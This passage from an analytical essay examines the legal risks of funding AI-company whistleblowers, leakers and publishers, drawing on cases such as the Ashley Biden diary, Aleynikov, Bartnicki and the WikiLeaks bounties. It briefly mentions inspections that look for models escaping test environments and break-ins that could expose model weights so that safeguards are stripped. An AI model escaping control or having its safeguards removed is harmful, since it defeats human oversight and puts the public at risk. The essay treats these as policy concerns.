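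Despite the immunity, the company may still sue for breach of contract or, if the insider broke into a computer to get the file, under computer crime law. Courts also have not settled how far the immunity protects someone who takes documents. Pepper Hamilton (2019), a law firm, discusses an employee who keeps files and refuses to return them because he says he took them to report a violation. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let a claim go ahead against an employee who had given his employer's files to his lawyer, because he had not yet established the facts needed for the immunity defence. An insider is safer describing the evidence to a lawyer before she copies anything.

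### One donor, three offers

Suppose a safety tester in California discovers that her company tested a model for four days instead of the four weeks it promised in its published framework. She has $2 million in unvested equity, and a donor wants to help her.

In the first version, the donor offers her $1 million for the test log and her managers' emails. She would break her NDA by accepting, and the donor would have induced the breach. If the log contains a trade secret, both could be liable for misappropriation, and the immunity would protect neither of them. She also might not be able to enforce the donor's promise to pay. All of this would still be true if the donor called the $1 million "compensation" but paid it only in exchange for the files.

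In the second version, the donor offers up to $200,000 for the tester's legal fees and pays her lawyer directly. The tester describes the log to the lawyer in confidence, and the lawyer helps her report to the state attorney general. The donor never sees the log. Professional rules in the United States generally let a lawyer accept a third party's money if the client agrees, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement and the client's information stays confidential. This arrangement is close to what LASST does. The risk returns if the donor pays only on condition that the tester publishes the log, or promises to cover any damages for breaking her NDA. Promising to cover damages would put the donor in the position that worried CBS.

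In the third version, the donor promises to replace half of any equity she loses because of a lawful report to the attorney general. If she loses all $2 million, she gets $1 million. California law protects the report, so the donor isn't asking her to do anything her employer could lawfully forbid. The immunity should also cover any trade secret in a confidential report. A company might argue that, because she was promised money, she did not report "solely" to expose a violation. The donor's lawyers should expect that argument, but it looks weak, because the money would only replace a loss and Congress pays people for such reports.

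The third offer needs conditions. The payment should not depend on the company losing its case or on how alarming her report is. An independent lawyer could confirm that her report was truthful and lawful and that it caused her loss. If she later recovers the equity in a retaliation suit, she should repay the donor. She should also disclose the promise to investigators from the start, given what happened to Bohorquez.

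Copying this arrangement for every worried insider would not be enough. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the tester might have no violation to report. She might then lack legal protection, which the donor could not supply.

### Giving insiders less to lose

Staff who evaluate risk at AI companies normally receive much of their pay in equity, which may lose value if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. A 2024 proposal would remove this conflict of interest by replacing the equity with cash of the same value, which could also reduce the need to compensate insiders for their losses.

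One objection to replacing equity with cash was the cost. A participant in the discussion estimated that mid-level technical staff earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so that switching 1,000 people to cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. But few of those staff evaluate risk, and switching a team of 30 who do would cost about $17 million a year at the same rates, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

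A subtler objection to paying evaluators in cash was that equity makes their warnings more credible, because colleagues can see that they are giving up money to deliver them. Evaluators on a different pay scale might also seem like outsiders whom the rest of the company could ignore. These are real drawbacks, but they don't justify giving the people who judge a release a large personal stake in its going ahead. Evaluators paid in cash would still have a salary to lose, though, and the change wouldn't help an engineer elsewhere in the company who found a problem.

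Outside inspections could also find some problems without an insider having to report them. According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), the philanthropic organisation SFC announced $5 million to $20 million in prize money in October 2026 for non-governmental bodies that get AI companies to help check one another's safety before release. The investor Jaan Tallinn is providing at least $5 million and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million.

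An independent auditor would start and supervise each inspection. It would hire a rival AI company to supply expert staff, computing power and AI systems. The inspections would look for dangers such as model theft or a model escaping its test environment. A tester worried about a four-day test could then answer an inspector's questions as part of her job, if her employer had authorised it. But the inspected company would have to agree to take part, and managers who wanted to hide a bad result could refuse or try to limit what the inspectors saw. Rivals might also go easy on each other if they expected to swap roles the following month.

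## The Ashley Biden diary: criminal liability for buying taken material

Paying for documents that someone had no right to take can lead to a criminal investigation as well as a lawsuit. In 2020, two people in Florida took Ashley Biden's diary while her father, Joe, was running for president, and sold it to Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover reporting. Both sellers pleaded guilty to a federal crime. Prosecutors investigated the buyers for more than three years but never charged them.

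### How the diary changed hands

Ashley Biden had been living with a friend in Delray Beach. When she moved out in June 2020, the friend let her leave some belongings there, including the diary, tax records, a camera and a storage card of family photographs. Two days later the friend invited Aimee Harris to stay in the room Biden had used. Harris found the belongings and in August asked Robert Kurlander to help her sell them, according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aimee Harris and Robert Kurlander* (2022).

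They first took the items to a fundraiser for Donald Trump's campaign. A campaign representative turned them down and told them to give everything to the FBI. Kurlander contacted Project Veritas the same day and sent it photographs. The group then paid for flights, a car and a luxury hotel in Manhattan.

At the hotel on 12 September, Harris explained how she had got the diary and said she could still get into the house, where there was more of Biden's property. A Project Veritas executive agreed to a first payment of $10,000. An employee told the pair that he wanted more of Biden's belongings, partly to authenticate the diary, and that these would make the items they had already handed over more valuable. Two days later Kurlander texted Harris that the group was taking "literally a stolen diary". Harris and Kurlander went back for more items and gave them to the employee in Florida. Project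 Veritas eventually paid them $20,000 each.

In response to the prosecutors' account, Project Veritas said its sources had always described the diary as abandoned. The sellers also admitted less in court than the charges alleged, at least in the passages quoted by Judge Analisa Torres (2023) in *In re Search Warrant dated November 5, 2021*. Harris said she had known she had no right to take the property, and Kurlander said he had known someone "wrongfully obtained" it. Neither passage mentions Project Veritas asking for more material.

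### Guilty pleas and sentences

Harris and Kurlander pleaded guilty in August 2022 to conspiring to transport stolen property across state lines, which carries up to five years in prison. In April 2024 a judge called Harris's conduct "despicable" and sentenced her to a month in prison and three months of home confinement, Newsday (2024) reported. The judge also ordered her to forfeit the $20,000 Project Veritas had paid her, according to Courthouse News. Kurlander cooperated with prosecutors and avoided prison at his June 2025 sentencing, according to Law360's *USA v. Harris et al*.

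### The searches and the claim to be doing journalism

In November 2021 the FBI searched the homes of James O'Keefe, the founder of Project Veritas, and two men who had worked on the diary story. Agents handcuffed O'Keefe, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Court allows government to review Project Veritas founder’s devices seized in raid*. They took 47 devices from the three homes. A magistrate judge had found probable cause to believe the searches would find evidence of six offences, including transporting and possessing stolen property, and aiding those crimes. Probable cause is a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

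Project Veritas called its work "ethical and legal" and its receipt of such material "routine, commonplace, and protected by the First Amendment", Fox News reported. It asked the court to keep the contents of the devices from investigators. Retired judge Barbara Jones reviewed the contents and found 943 relevant documents. She ruled that some were unrelated to newsgathering and that, for the rest, the government's need outweighed the reporter's privilege, which limits when journalists must hand over material.

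Torres accepted Jones's recommendation without deciding which documents counted as journalism. She held that the privilege cannot stop the government from investigating whether a journalist committed a crime. She wrote that the First Amendment can protect someone who publishes information that a source obtained illegally, but it does not protect taking part in the theft. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld her order in *In re: Search Warrant dated November 3, 2021* (2024), a decision that does not bind later courts.

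Communications with a lawyer lose their protection from disclosure if they help to commit or hide a crime. Torres found probable cause to believe that ten of Project Veritas's documents did so. Nine of them concerned its contracts with the two sellers.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation objected that a right to publish stolen documents is meaningless if journalists cannot possess them. This is a serious objection to prosecuting possession alone, but it is less persuasive for the conduct prosecutors alleged here, which included asking the sellers to go back for more material.

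On 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump returned to office, the Justice Department said it would not charge anyone affiliated with Project Veritas, according to a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Won’t Charge Project Veritas* (2025). Prosecutors told Torres that the grand jury investigation had closed, according to The Post Millennial's *Criminal investigation into James O’Keefe over Ashley Biden diary dropped by DOJ*. Prosecutors can drop a case because they doubt they can prove what a buyer knew, or because new leaders have other priorities, so the decision does not establish that the purchase was lawful.

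### Taking, moving, buying, asking and publishing

Project Veritas never published the diary. The Intercept (2022) reported that one of Project Veritas's people leaked it to National File, another conservative outlet, which published it in October 2020.

| Act | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the diary and other belongings | Harris, and later Kurlander | No separate federal theft charge |
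| Moving them across state lines | Harris and Kurlander, and allegedly a Project Veritas employee | The two sellers admitted conspiracy; the employee faced no charge |
| Buying and keeping them | Project Veritas | Investigated, never tested at trial |
| Asking for more | A Project Veritas employee, allegedly | Investigated, never tested at trial |
| Publishing the diary | National File | No known charge |

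NBC DFW's *Two Florida Residents Plead Guilty in Scheme* explains that news organisations are generally not liable for receiving stolen material if they had no part in the theft, but that encouraging a theft and then knowingly paying for the results can be a crime. The alleged request for more belongings was therefore the most legally risky part of the deal for Project Veritas. One reason for the request was to check that the diary was genuine, which any careful payer would want to do. A donor who was offered an alarming AI safety memo would also want proof that it was genuine, and the most convincing proof might be another confidential file.

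### When the stolen thing is a digital copy

The federal stolen-property laws in the diary case cover "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000. It therefore matters that Harris took the physical diary, leaving Biden without it, while an employee who copies a file leaves her employer with the original.

The leading decision on digital copies is *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its trading code to a server in Germany before leaving for a new job. A jury convicted him, and he spent about a year in prison. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that later ruled on the Project Veritas searches, then threw out the convictions. It held that the code was not stolen "goods" because he had only copied it electronically, without taking control of a physical object or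 depriving Goldman of the code.

A year later the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, who had printed his employer's trading code at the office and carried the pages home. Both men had taken much the same kind of information, but the federal stolen-property law applied only to the one who took it on paper. Courts outside the Second Circuit don't have to follow its rulings.

Copying electronic files can still be a crime under other laws. New York later convicted Aleynikov under a state law on copying secret scientific material, and its highest court upheld the conviction in 2018. Federal fraud law can also apply to confidential business information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a Wall Street Journal reporter who gave stockbrokers the contents of forthcoming columns for money, and of someone who helped him.

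### Buying a stolen trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to buy or receive a stolen trade secret. An individual can get up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- the information was a trade secret related to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce;
- the defendant bought, received or possessed it;
- the defendant knew that someone had stolen it or obtained it without authorisation;
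- the defendant intended to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner;
- the defendant intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

Criminal liability requires a higher standard of knowledge than a civil suit, where a payer can be liable if he merely had reason to know the secret's origin. But the Supreme Court has held that courts may treat someone as knowing the truth if he strongly suspects it and deliberately avoids confirming it, which is called "willful blindness". A payer who buys a document marked "confidential" from an employee bound by an NDA would struggle to claim that he assumed the company had agreed to the sale.

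The requirement of economic benefit is the best defence for a donor who wants only to warn the public. A rival that buys a model design plans to make money from it, but a safety charity may not. Prosecutors could answer that the insider benefits economically when the charity pays her. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that, because the charity would be paying for the secret rather than profiting from it.

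The injury requirement is also hard to apply. Losing the exclusive use of a testing method would injure an AI company. If the public learns that managers shortened a test, the company may lose customers, but that harm comes from its conduct becoming known rather than from a competitor using its secret.

A harsher section of the Act applies to anyone who knowingly buys a stolen trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent. The maximum prison sentence rises to 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the buyer intended an economic benefit for anyone or an injury to the owner. A donor who bought a confidential test method from an American company and gave it to another country's AI safety institute could therefore have a weaker defence than one who published it. It is unclear whether a court would count help with safety testing as the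 kind of benefit Congress had in mind.

California has a law aimed more directly at the payer. Section 499c of its Penal Code makes it a crime to promise, offer or give a current or former employee a benefit for handing over a trade secret without authorisation. The payer need not seek an economic benefit from the secret, and an offer can be enough even if the employee refuses it.

### Paying someone to get into a computer

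The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by going into parts of it that are off limits. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison, but it is five years if the person acted for private financial gain, so a payment can turn a misdemeanour into a felony.

A payer can be criminally liable without touching the computer. Someone who intentionally encourages or helps another person to commit a federal crime can receive the same punishment as the person who commits it. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime and, under the general federal law, a step towards carrying it out by one of the people involved. The plan doesn't have to succeed, so a payer can be guilty of conspiracy even if the insider's stolen password no longer works.

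The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had agreed to look up a licence plate for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that he had not broken this law, because it does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. By the same reasoning, an AI company employee who sells a file from a folder she may open probably has not violated it. The Court left open whether a written policy can put a folder off limits without a technical barrier.

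State law can also fill this gap. California makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and take or copy data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this law can apply to people with valid logins. The case involved a private investigator who had paid a police officer and a telephone company employee for confidential records.

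Florida prosecutors have accused a journalist, Tim Burke, of misusing another news outlet's login to reach unreleased footage on a protected website. His lawyers reply that the password was openly available on the internet and that he was doing good digital journalism, The Desk (2025) reported. An associate admitted his role in the scheme, cooperated, and received home detention rather than prison. The case shows how risky it is to assume that a working password amounts to permission, although it doesn't involve a payment to an insider.

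### A donor who buys a memo already copied

Suppose the California tester in the earlier example copies a memo recording that her company tested a model for four days instead of four weeks. She meets a donor only after copying it, and the donor pays her $50,000 for the memo.

The donor cannot have encouraged copying that was already complete, so he did not aid or conspire in it. If the memo records only the length of the test, it probably isn't a trade secret. If she sends the memo electronically, a court that follows *Aleynikov* would not treat it as stolen goods.

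The outcome is much less certain if the memo also contains the prompts and tools used in the test. The memo could then be a trade secret, and the donor would know that the tester had no right to sell it. Whether the donor had committed the federal crime would depend on what economic benefit he intended and what harm to the company he expected. California prosecutors would not have to prove an intended economic benefit, because the state law covers rewarding an employee for handing over a trade secret.

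### A donor who asks for more files

The donor reads the memo, then offers the tester another $50,000 to prove it is genuine by getting the complete test logs and her managers' emails. He is now requesting a future act, as the Project Veritas employee allegedly did.

If he knows she will have to use a colleague's password and she agrees, both face an obvious risk of prosecution for conspiracy to commit a computer crime. Once she gets in, he could be liable for encouraging the crime. His concern for public safety would not change the elements of the offence, though a judge might consider it at sentencing.

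The law is less clear if her own account already gives her access to the logs. *Van Buren* probably rules out the federal computer charge, but not a charge under California's broader law or for conspiring to steal trade secrets. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors who charge a conspiracy or attempt to steal a trade secret need not prove that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendants believed it was. A donor who expected the logs to reveal how the company builds its tests could therefore be guilty even if the logs contained nothing of value.

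If the tester refuses, there is no agreement and so no conspiracy between them. But the donor may already have broken California's law by offering to pay for a trade secret.

### A donor who pays for a lawyer

A third donor pays a lawyer to advise the tester and take her report to the state attorney general. The donor neither asks for her files nor sees them. Paying for legal advice is lawful, and he has not bought or received anything the company owns. The federal immunity for confidential reports to lawyers and officials protects the tester from criminal and civil liability under trade secret law.

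If the tester used a colleague's password before she saw the lawyer, she could still face charges for that. The donor should not, since he had no part in it, but he could be in trouble if he had told her to get the files first. The immunity is also in doubt if she has no violation to report.

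## WikiLeaks bounties and donations to publishers of AI leaks

Someone who wants AI companies' secrets published can give money to a publisher instead of an insider. WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded in 2006 to publish secret documents, has combined the two approaches by asking the public to fund rewards for people who leak particular documents.

### The $100,000 offer for a trade agreement

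On 2 June 2015 WikiLeaks set out to raise $100,000 for whoever leaked the full text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States and 11 other countries were negotiating in secret. "No more secrecy. No more excuses," Assange said in a statement (Common Dreams, 2015). Only three of the 29 chapters had leaked by then, according to CIO. WikiLeaks also let people pledge money for other documents on its most-wanted list.

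The offer covered the 26 chapters that were still secret, as de Bourmont reported in *Wikileaks’ Julian Assange Is Offering $100K Bounty*. By 11 August WikiLeaks had raised more than $100,000, according to The Washington Times (2015). That day it started raising €100,000 for inside information on a planned trade agreement between the United States and the European Union. It had about a fifth of that by early afternoon, some of it from the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, according to DW's *WikiLeaks to pay for TTIP dirt* (2015).

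It is much harder to show that the money prompted any leaks. IBTimes UK's *WikiLeaks takes on TTIP deal with €100,000 reward* noted that WikiLeaks had published large parts of the Pacific agreement and of another on trade in services "following similar crowdfunding campaigns". But three chapters of the Pacific agreement had leaked before any reward was offered. WikiLeaks published the final version of the intellectual property chapter in October 2015, after publishing drafts of it in 2013 and 2014. Whoever supplied the final version may have wanted the money, or may have been the same source as before.

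The reward was for the full text, so someone who could copy only one chapter apparently could not claim it. The governments released the full text themselves that November, so the bounty could have brought it out at most five months early.

A trade agreement is also unusually easy to put a bounty on. Everyone knew that the text existed and how many chapters it had, and the official version would eventually expose a forgery. A donor looking for hidden dangers at an AI company usually doesn't know which document to ask for. Offering $100,000 for "proof that managers hid a dangerous test result" invites people to forge it or present an ordinary result as a scandal.

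### What publishers may do with stolen information

American law treats publishing stolen information far more leniently than stealing it. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which began when someone illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. One of them talked about going to their opponents' homes "to blow off their front porches". The head of a local group opposed to the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, who played it on air. The union officials sued under wiretapping laws that forbid people to disclose a call they have reason to know was illegally intercepted.

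The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. The majority reasoned that the broadcasters had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully and had aired something of public concern (opinions reproduced on FindLaw). It added that a journalist who steals documents can still go to prison, however newsworthy the documents are.

Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, read the ruling narrowly, and the other four could not have formed a majority without them. Breyer stressed that the call had raised a threat of physical harm to others and pointed out that trade secret law permits some disclosures relevant to public health or safety. This reasoning would help a publisher of a leaked memo showing that an AI company had hidden a serious danger.

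It would help much less with a leaked model design. The Court left open whether the First Amendment protects the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2003 the California Supreme Court decided that it does not protect disclosure when the secret is of no public concern, according to *A Journalist’s Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained*, by Clary, Griffin and colleagues for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

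The protection also applies mainly to the publisher. In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), a congressman had given journalists an illegal recording of a call between other politicians. A federal appeals court held that he had no First Amendment right to do so, because he owed a duty of confidentiality as a member of the ethics committee. An AI company could argue that an employee who signed an NDA is in a similar position. If that is right, a newspaper might lawfully print a memo that its source had no right to hand over.

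Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Bartnicki*, argued that people would make fewer illegal recordings if nobody could publish them. He compared this with laws against receiving stolen goods, which make theft less profitable. The majority replied that nobody had produced evidence for this, and that people rarely risk prosecution to pass on a recording when they expect neither money nor praise. A bounty does offer money, so Rehnquist's argument is stronger against a publisher who advertises a reward than it was against a radio host who paid nothing for the tape.

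### Asking before the theft or after it

In later cases, courts have mostly looked at whether the publisher got involved before or after the source broke the law. In *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000), for example, a source was illegally recording phone calls, and a reporter asked him for more tapes and told him not to edit them, so that nobody could question their authenticity. A federal appeals court held that the reporter and the television station could be liable for taking part in the recordings.

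In 2019, a federal court in New York ruled that the First Amendment protected WikiLeaks in a case over emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. WikiLeaks had allegedly asked for the emails and coordinated their release, but it had no role in the hacking. The court contrasted "a solicitation to steal documents" with a request for documents that someone has already stolen.

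In *Allen v. Beirich* (2021), the publisher kept its legal protection even though it had allegedly paid for the documents after they were taken. In May 2015 an accountant for the National Alliance, a white supremacist group, scanned thousands of its confidential documents and took the copies. Three days later he contacted the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation that tracks extremists, and allegedly sold it the documents for more than $5,000. The SPLC used them to reveal that Glen Allen, a lawyer for the city of Baltimore, had paid dues to the group. Baltimore dismissed Allen, and he sued the SPLC.

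In *Allen v. Beirich* (Keenan, 2021), a federal appeals court rejected Allen's argument that the payment made the SPLC a participant in the theft, because he had not plausibly alleged that the SPLC offered or paid anything before the accountant took the documents. The decision is encouraging for a publisher who pays for documents that have already been taken, but it does not bind later courts. It also concerned damages for publishing the information, so it did not decide whether buying stolen documents can be a crime, the question prosecutors investigated in the Ashley Biden diary case.

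A public bounty makes it hard to ask for documents already taken without also soliciting theft. WikiLeaks' offer was open both to a trade official who already had the text at home and to one who would have to steal it. WikiLeaks could argue that it was asking only for documents that had already leaked, but a prosecutor could reply that it had advertised the reward before the theft. Limiting a bounty to material taken before the announcement would reduce this risk, though a publisher might struggle to check when an anonymous source took a file.

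Donors might not have the same legal protection as publishers. Clary and colleagues describe cases where trial courts denied this protection to defendants outside the news media who had allegedly conspired with others to spread hacked emails. One defendant was a publicist working for Qatar. A donor who helps choose the targets or plan the release may look more like that publicist than like a newspaper subscriber.

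### The case against Assange

US prosecutors argued that Assange had gone beyond publishing by asking for secrets. In late 2009 WikiLeaks posted a list of "Most Wanted Leaks" that included bulk classified documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced*, he used the list to recruit people with access to secrets and hackers who could break in. In its 2019 charges, the department alleged that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had responded to this appeal.

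In 2010 Manning downloaded hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and sent them to WikiLeaks. When she told Assange that she had almost nothing left, he replied, "curious eyes never run dry in my experience". Prosecutors treated this as encouragement to take more. When they announced Assange's guilty plea, they did not describe any payment to her. If they can base a charge on a wish list and such a remark, an advertised reward would give them stronger evidence of encouragement.

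In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison. Assange told the court that he had been "working as a journalist" when he encouraged his source to give him supposedly classified material to publish. He said he believed the First Amendment protected this but accepted that such a case would be hard to win, according to WUFT's *WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleads guilty* (2024).

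Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much the plea damaged press freedom. Rottman, in *A resolution in the Julian Assange case*, emphasises that it ended the case before any American court could rule on the charges that treated publication alone as a crime. The Reporters Committee, where he works, thought this avoided a potentially dangerous precedent. Oman Observer's *Assange’s plea deal sets a precedent* (2024) is more pessimistic because the government had for the first time succeeded in treating the gathering and publishing of secrets as a crime.

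Prosecutors originally alleged that Assange tried to help Manning crack a password, which journalists don't normally do. Emptywheel's blog post *The Damaging Precedent of the Julian Assange Espionage Guilty Plea* (2024) objects that they left this out of the facts he admitted in his plea agreement. The remaining facts are closer to ordinary reporting on secrets.

Assange's guilty plea doesn't oblige any court to accept the prosecutors' theory, but it may make prosecutors more willing to use that theory again, and other publishers will know what he went through to fight it.

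The Espionage Act, under which prosecutors charged Assange, covers national defence information, so it would not apply to most memos about a shortened safety test. It could apply to leaked tests of an AI system for military use, or to an AI company's cyberweapons research for the government. A publisher who posts a wish list for "everything on dangerous capabilities" may receive some documents that the Act covers and others that it doesn't, and be unable to tell them apart.

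### A request to fund leaks from AI companies

Samuel Shadrach, a software developer in India, has asked for donations to support AI leaks, but not to buy documents. In a request on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, he proposes to write a guide for insiders at AI companies who leak classified information. He would also train journalists and YouTubers to handle such material safely and to understand the risks of AI. He asks for $20,000 to work for six months, $80,000 to employ two people for a year, or $200,000 to employ five.

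The largest of these sums is only a tenth of the $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo thought he might lose. A fund that compensates insiders for their losses could spend that sum on one person, while Shadrach hopes a single guide could help many insiders.

His main argument is that one insider with documents would convince more people of the danger of AI than hundreds of people making speculative arguments. He thinks most people are bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures but good at reasoning about clear evidence. As an analogy, he compares a world in which many people speculate that a spy agency has built secret ways into computer systems with one in which nobody speculates but a whistleblower like Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance in 2013, produces proof.

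The exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements gives this some support, since the company backed down after Vox published the terms. But OpenAI gave up little by dropping them. Shadrach wants a complete global ban on AI research, and his own favourite example suggests that a leak would fall far short of that. He concedes that Snowden's revelations have not yet led to major changes in surveillance.

Documents also persuade people only of what they show. A test log can establish that a model helped someone design a weapon last month, but not that a later model will escape human control, which is the kind of claim Shadrach says people struggle to reason about.

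He assumes that much of what AI companies know will soon become classified, and the guide is for people prepared to break the law. He guesses that a top software developer at an AI company would have at least a 50% chance of succeeding without help, and that a guide might raise this to 70%. But he also says that Snowden is the only person in the past 30 years to have leaked classified US information and stayed out of prison. An optimistic guide could therefore seriously harm the people it is meant to help.

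Shadrach admits his biggest weakness is a lack of legal knowledge, and he wants to recruit someone who has it. He argues that people who train journalists in security are unlikely to face legal trouble. The guide for leakers looks riskier, particularly if he also answers questions from individual insiders before they act, because the reporter in *Peavy* was liable partly because of advice he gave a source.

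### Should it matter whether the source is a hacker?

Shadrach would support outside hackers as well as insiders. He says excluding hackers would greatly reduce how much information comes out. He sees no moral difference between the two, because both expose important information about people without their consent.

Despite that similarity, insiders and hackers differ in other ways. An insider has usually seen how the company reached a decision and can explain what a document means. She may also have tried to fix the problem internally first. A hacker takes whatever he can reach and may not know, for example, that managers later repeated a failed test. He also has to break into the company's systems, whereas an insider may copy a file she was allowed to open.

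Publishers may not know who a hacker works for, either. Shadrach cites the 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails by someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 as an example of a useful hack. US prosecutors later attributed that identity to Russian military intelligence officers. A donor who offers the same support to insiders and hackers could unknowingly help a government that wants to embarrass a rival country's AI companies or steal from them.

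Security is an even greater concern when the target is an AI company. Someone who breaks in to find a safety memo might also reach a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Test results on biological weapons may also contain the instructions the company was trying to keep from the public. An insider can leak these things too, but encouraging outsiders to break in increases the number of people who might find them.

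Shadrach expects sources and journalists to remove most personal details that have no political importance. He would accept it if they didn't, because he thinks it is worse for powerful organisations to keep secrets. But the evidence he hopes for includes company leaders' diaries and private emails, which might reveal whose lives they value most. Those would be hard to publish without exposing family members and colleagues who have made no decisions about AI.

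Leaks could also make companies share less with their own safety staff. OpenAI already searches internal messages to find the sources of news articles, and in October 2026 it dismissed three people over their handling of sensitive information. If a group that trains AI evaluators also supported hackers, companies would have a good excuse to keep those evaluators out. This objection has limits, because a company can invoke trust to avoid any scrutiny. It is strongest against support for break-ins, which no company can be expected to tolerate.

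### Anthropic's accidental exposures

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed two different kinds of unpublished material. First, it left draft documents publicly accessible online. Journalists reported on one of them, a draft announcement of the unreleased model Claude Mythos in which Anthropic warned of serious cybersecurity risks. Days later, the company included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public software release, and developers quickly copied the code.

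Nobody had to pay an insider for any of this. The draft gave the public an early look at a danger that Anthropic took seriously, although the company was evidently preparing to announce the model anyway. The code, about half a million lines, was mainly useful to competitors and curious programmers. It showed how Anthropic had built a successful product and which features it was working on, but much less about whether its models were dangerous.

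A buyer who judged material by its secrecy or size would have paid far more for the code than for the draft. These leaks were accidental, so they can't show what people would leak for a reward, but they suggest that a bounty for "internal documents from AI companies" would attract plenty of commercially valuable material with little bearing on safety. Such material is also the most likely to contain trade secrets.

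### Three ways to fund a publisher

The way a donor pays a publisher can influence which leaks it looks for and how carefully it handles them.

| What the donor pays for | Effect on the publisher | Legal risk to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Work already published | Rewards reporting that the donor can judge; a regular prize may encourage more of it | Low if the donor promised nothing beforehand |
| General support | Covers staff, checking and lawyers whether or not a leak arrives | Low if the donor does not direct the search for leaks |
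| Each new leak | Encourages the publisher to find more documents and publish them quickly | Higher, because the offer comes before the leak and may encourage a theft |

Suppose a publisher receives ten confidential files from an AI company. One shows that managers cut a safety test from four weeks to four days, and the other nine describe how the company builds its models. If a donor pays $10,000 for each file published, the publisher would receive $100,000 for printing all ten, but only $10,000 for printing just the one that the public needs. The publisher would also have a reason to ask the source for more files.

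A publisher given a general grant of $100,000 would receive the same amount whether it printed ten files or none. It could spend the money on a lawyer and an expert who can remove dangerous technical details. But the donor may pay for a year in which no important leak arrives.

A donation for past work avoids that problem, and the donor can first check whether the publisher verified the documents and protected people's privacy. But the money arrives too late to pay for verification, so it suits established publishers better than new ones. If the donor privately promises the money while the publisher is still negotiating with a source, the donation is effectively a payment for a new leak.

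In its trade campaigns, WikiLeaks pooled donations, some perhaps as small as $20, into a bounty to pass on to a source. Prosecutors are unlikely to target a small donor. The organiser, who writes the terms and deals with the source, takes on most of the risk.

Organisers also have to be honest with donors about where the money goes. In 2026 the Justice Department charged the SPLC with defrauding its donors, alleging that it had used $4.1 million in tax-exempt funds to pay informants inside extremist groups. The charges do not stem from the general practice of paying informants, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. says it has obtained superseding indictment*. According to a passage that Above the Law quotes, prosecutors also allege that one paid informant stole 25 boxes of an extremist group's documents in 2014. The informant and a senior SPLC employee who knew about the theft allegedly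 arranged payment for copying the documents.

Heidi Beirich, a former SPLC official whom Allen had sued in the earlier case, pleaded not guilty in August 2026, as Deese (2026) reported in *Former SPLC chief financial officer pleads not guilty in donor fraud case*. The same month, a judge refused the SPLC's request to dismiss the charges against it as vindictive, according to Law360's *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*. The ruling does not mean the allegations are true. But a publisher that raises money for "reporting on AI safety" and plans to use some of it to pay sources would be wise to tell donors before they give.

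## Bank data sold to tax authorities: rewards for unlawfully taken evidence

Since 2006 or 2007, German authorities have bought client data from bank employees who had no right to take it. Unlike a private donor, they could pay millions and use the data in court. Their purchases are the best available test of whether paying for unlawfully taken material leads people to take more.

### Heinrich Kieber's disc

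The first seller was Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT, a bank owned by Liechtenstein's princely family. He copied confidential client records in 2002 and later left the bank. In 2006 he approached the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. It eventually paid him about €4.2 million for a disc of records on German clients (Johannesen and Stolper, *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, 2017), though other reports put the price as high as €5 million. He allegedly also sold data to British and American authorities, according to Accountancy Age's *Interpol hunts Liechtenstein mole*.

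The affair became public in February 2008, when prosecutors searched the villa of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, in front of television cameras. He later received a two-year suspended prison sentence for tax evasion. By March 2010 investigators had worked through only a third of the data, but they had opened 588 cases, and suspects had paid about €200 million in taxes and court-ordered sums. These figures come from *Konsequenzen aus den Angeboten von Steuersünder-Datensätzen* (2010), the federal government's written answer to questions from members of parliament. The €200 million was already at least 40 times the price of the disc.

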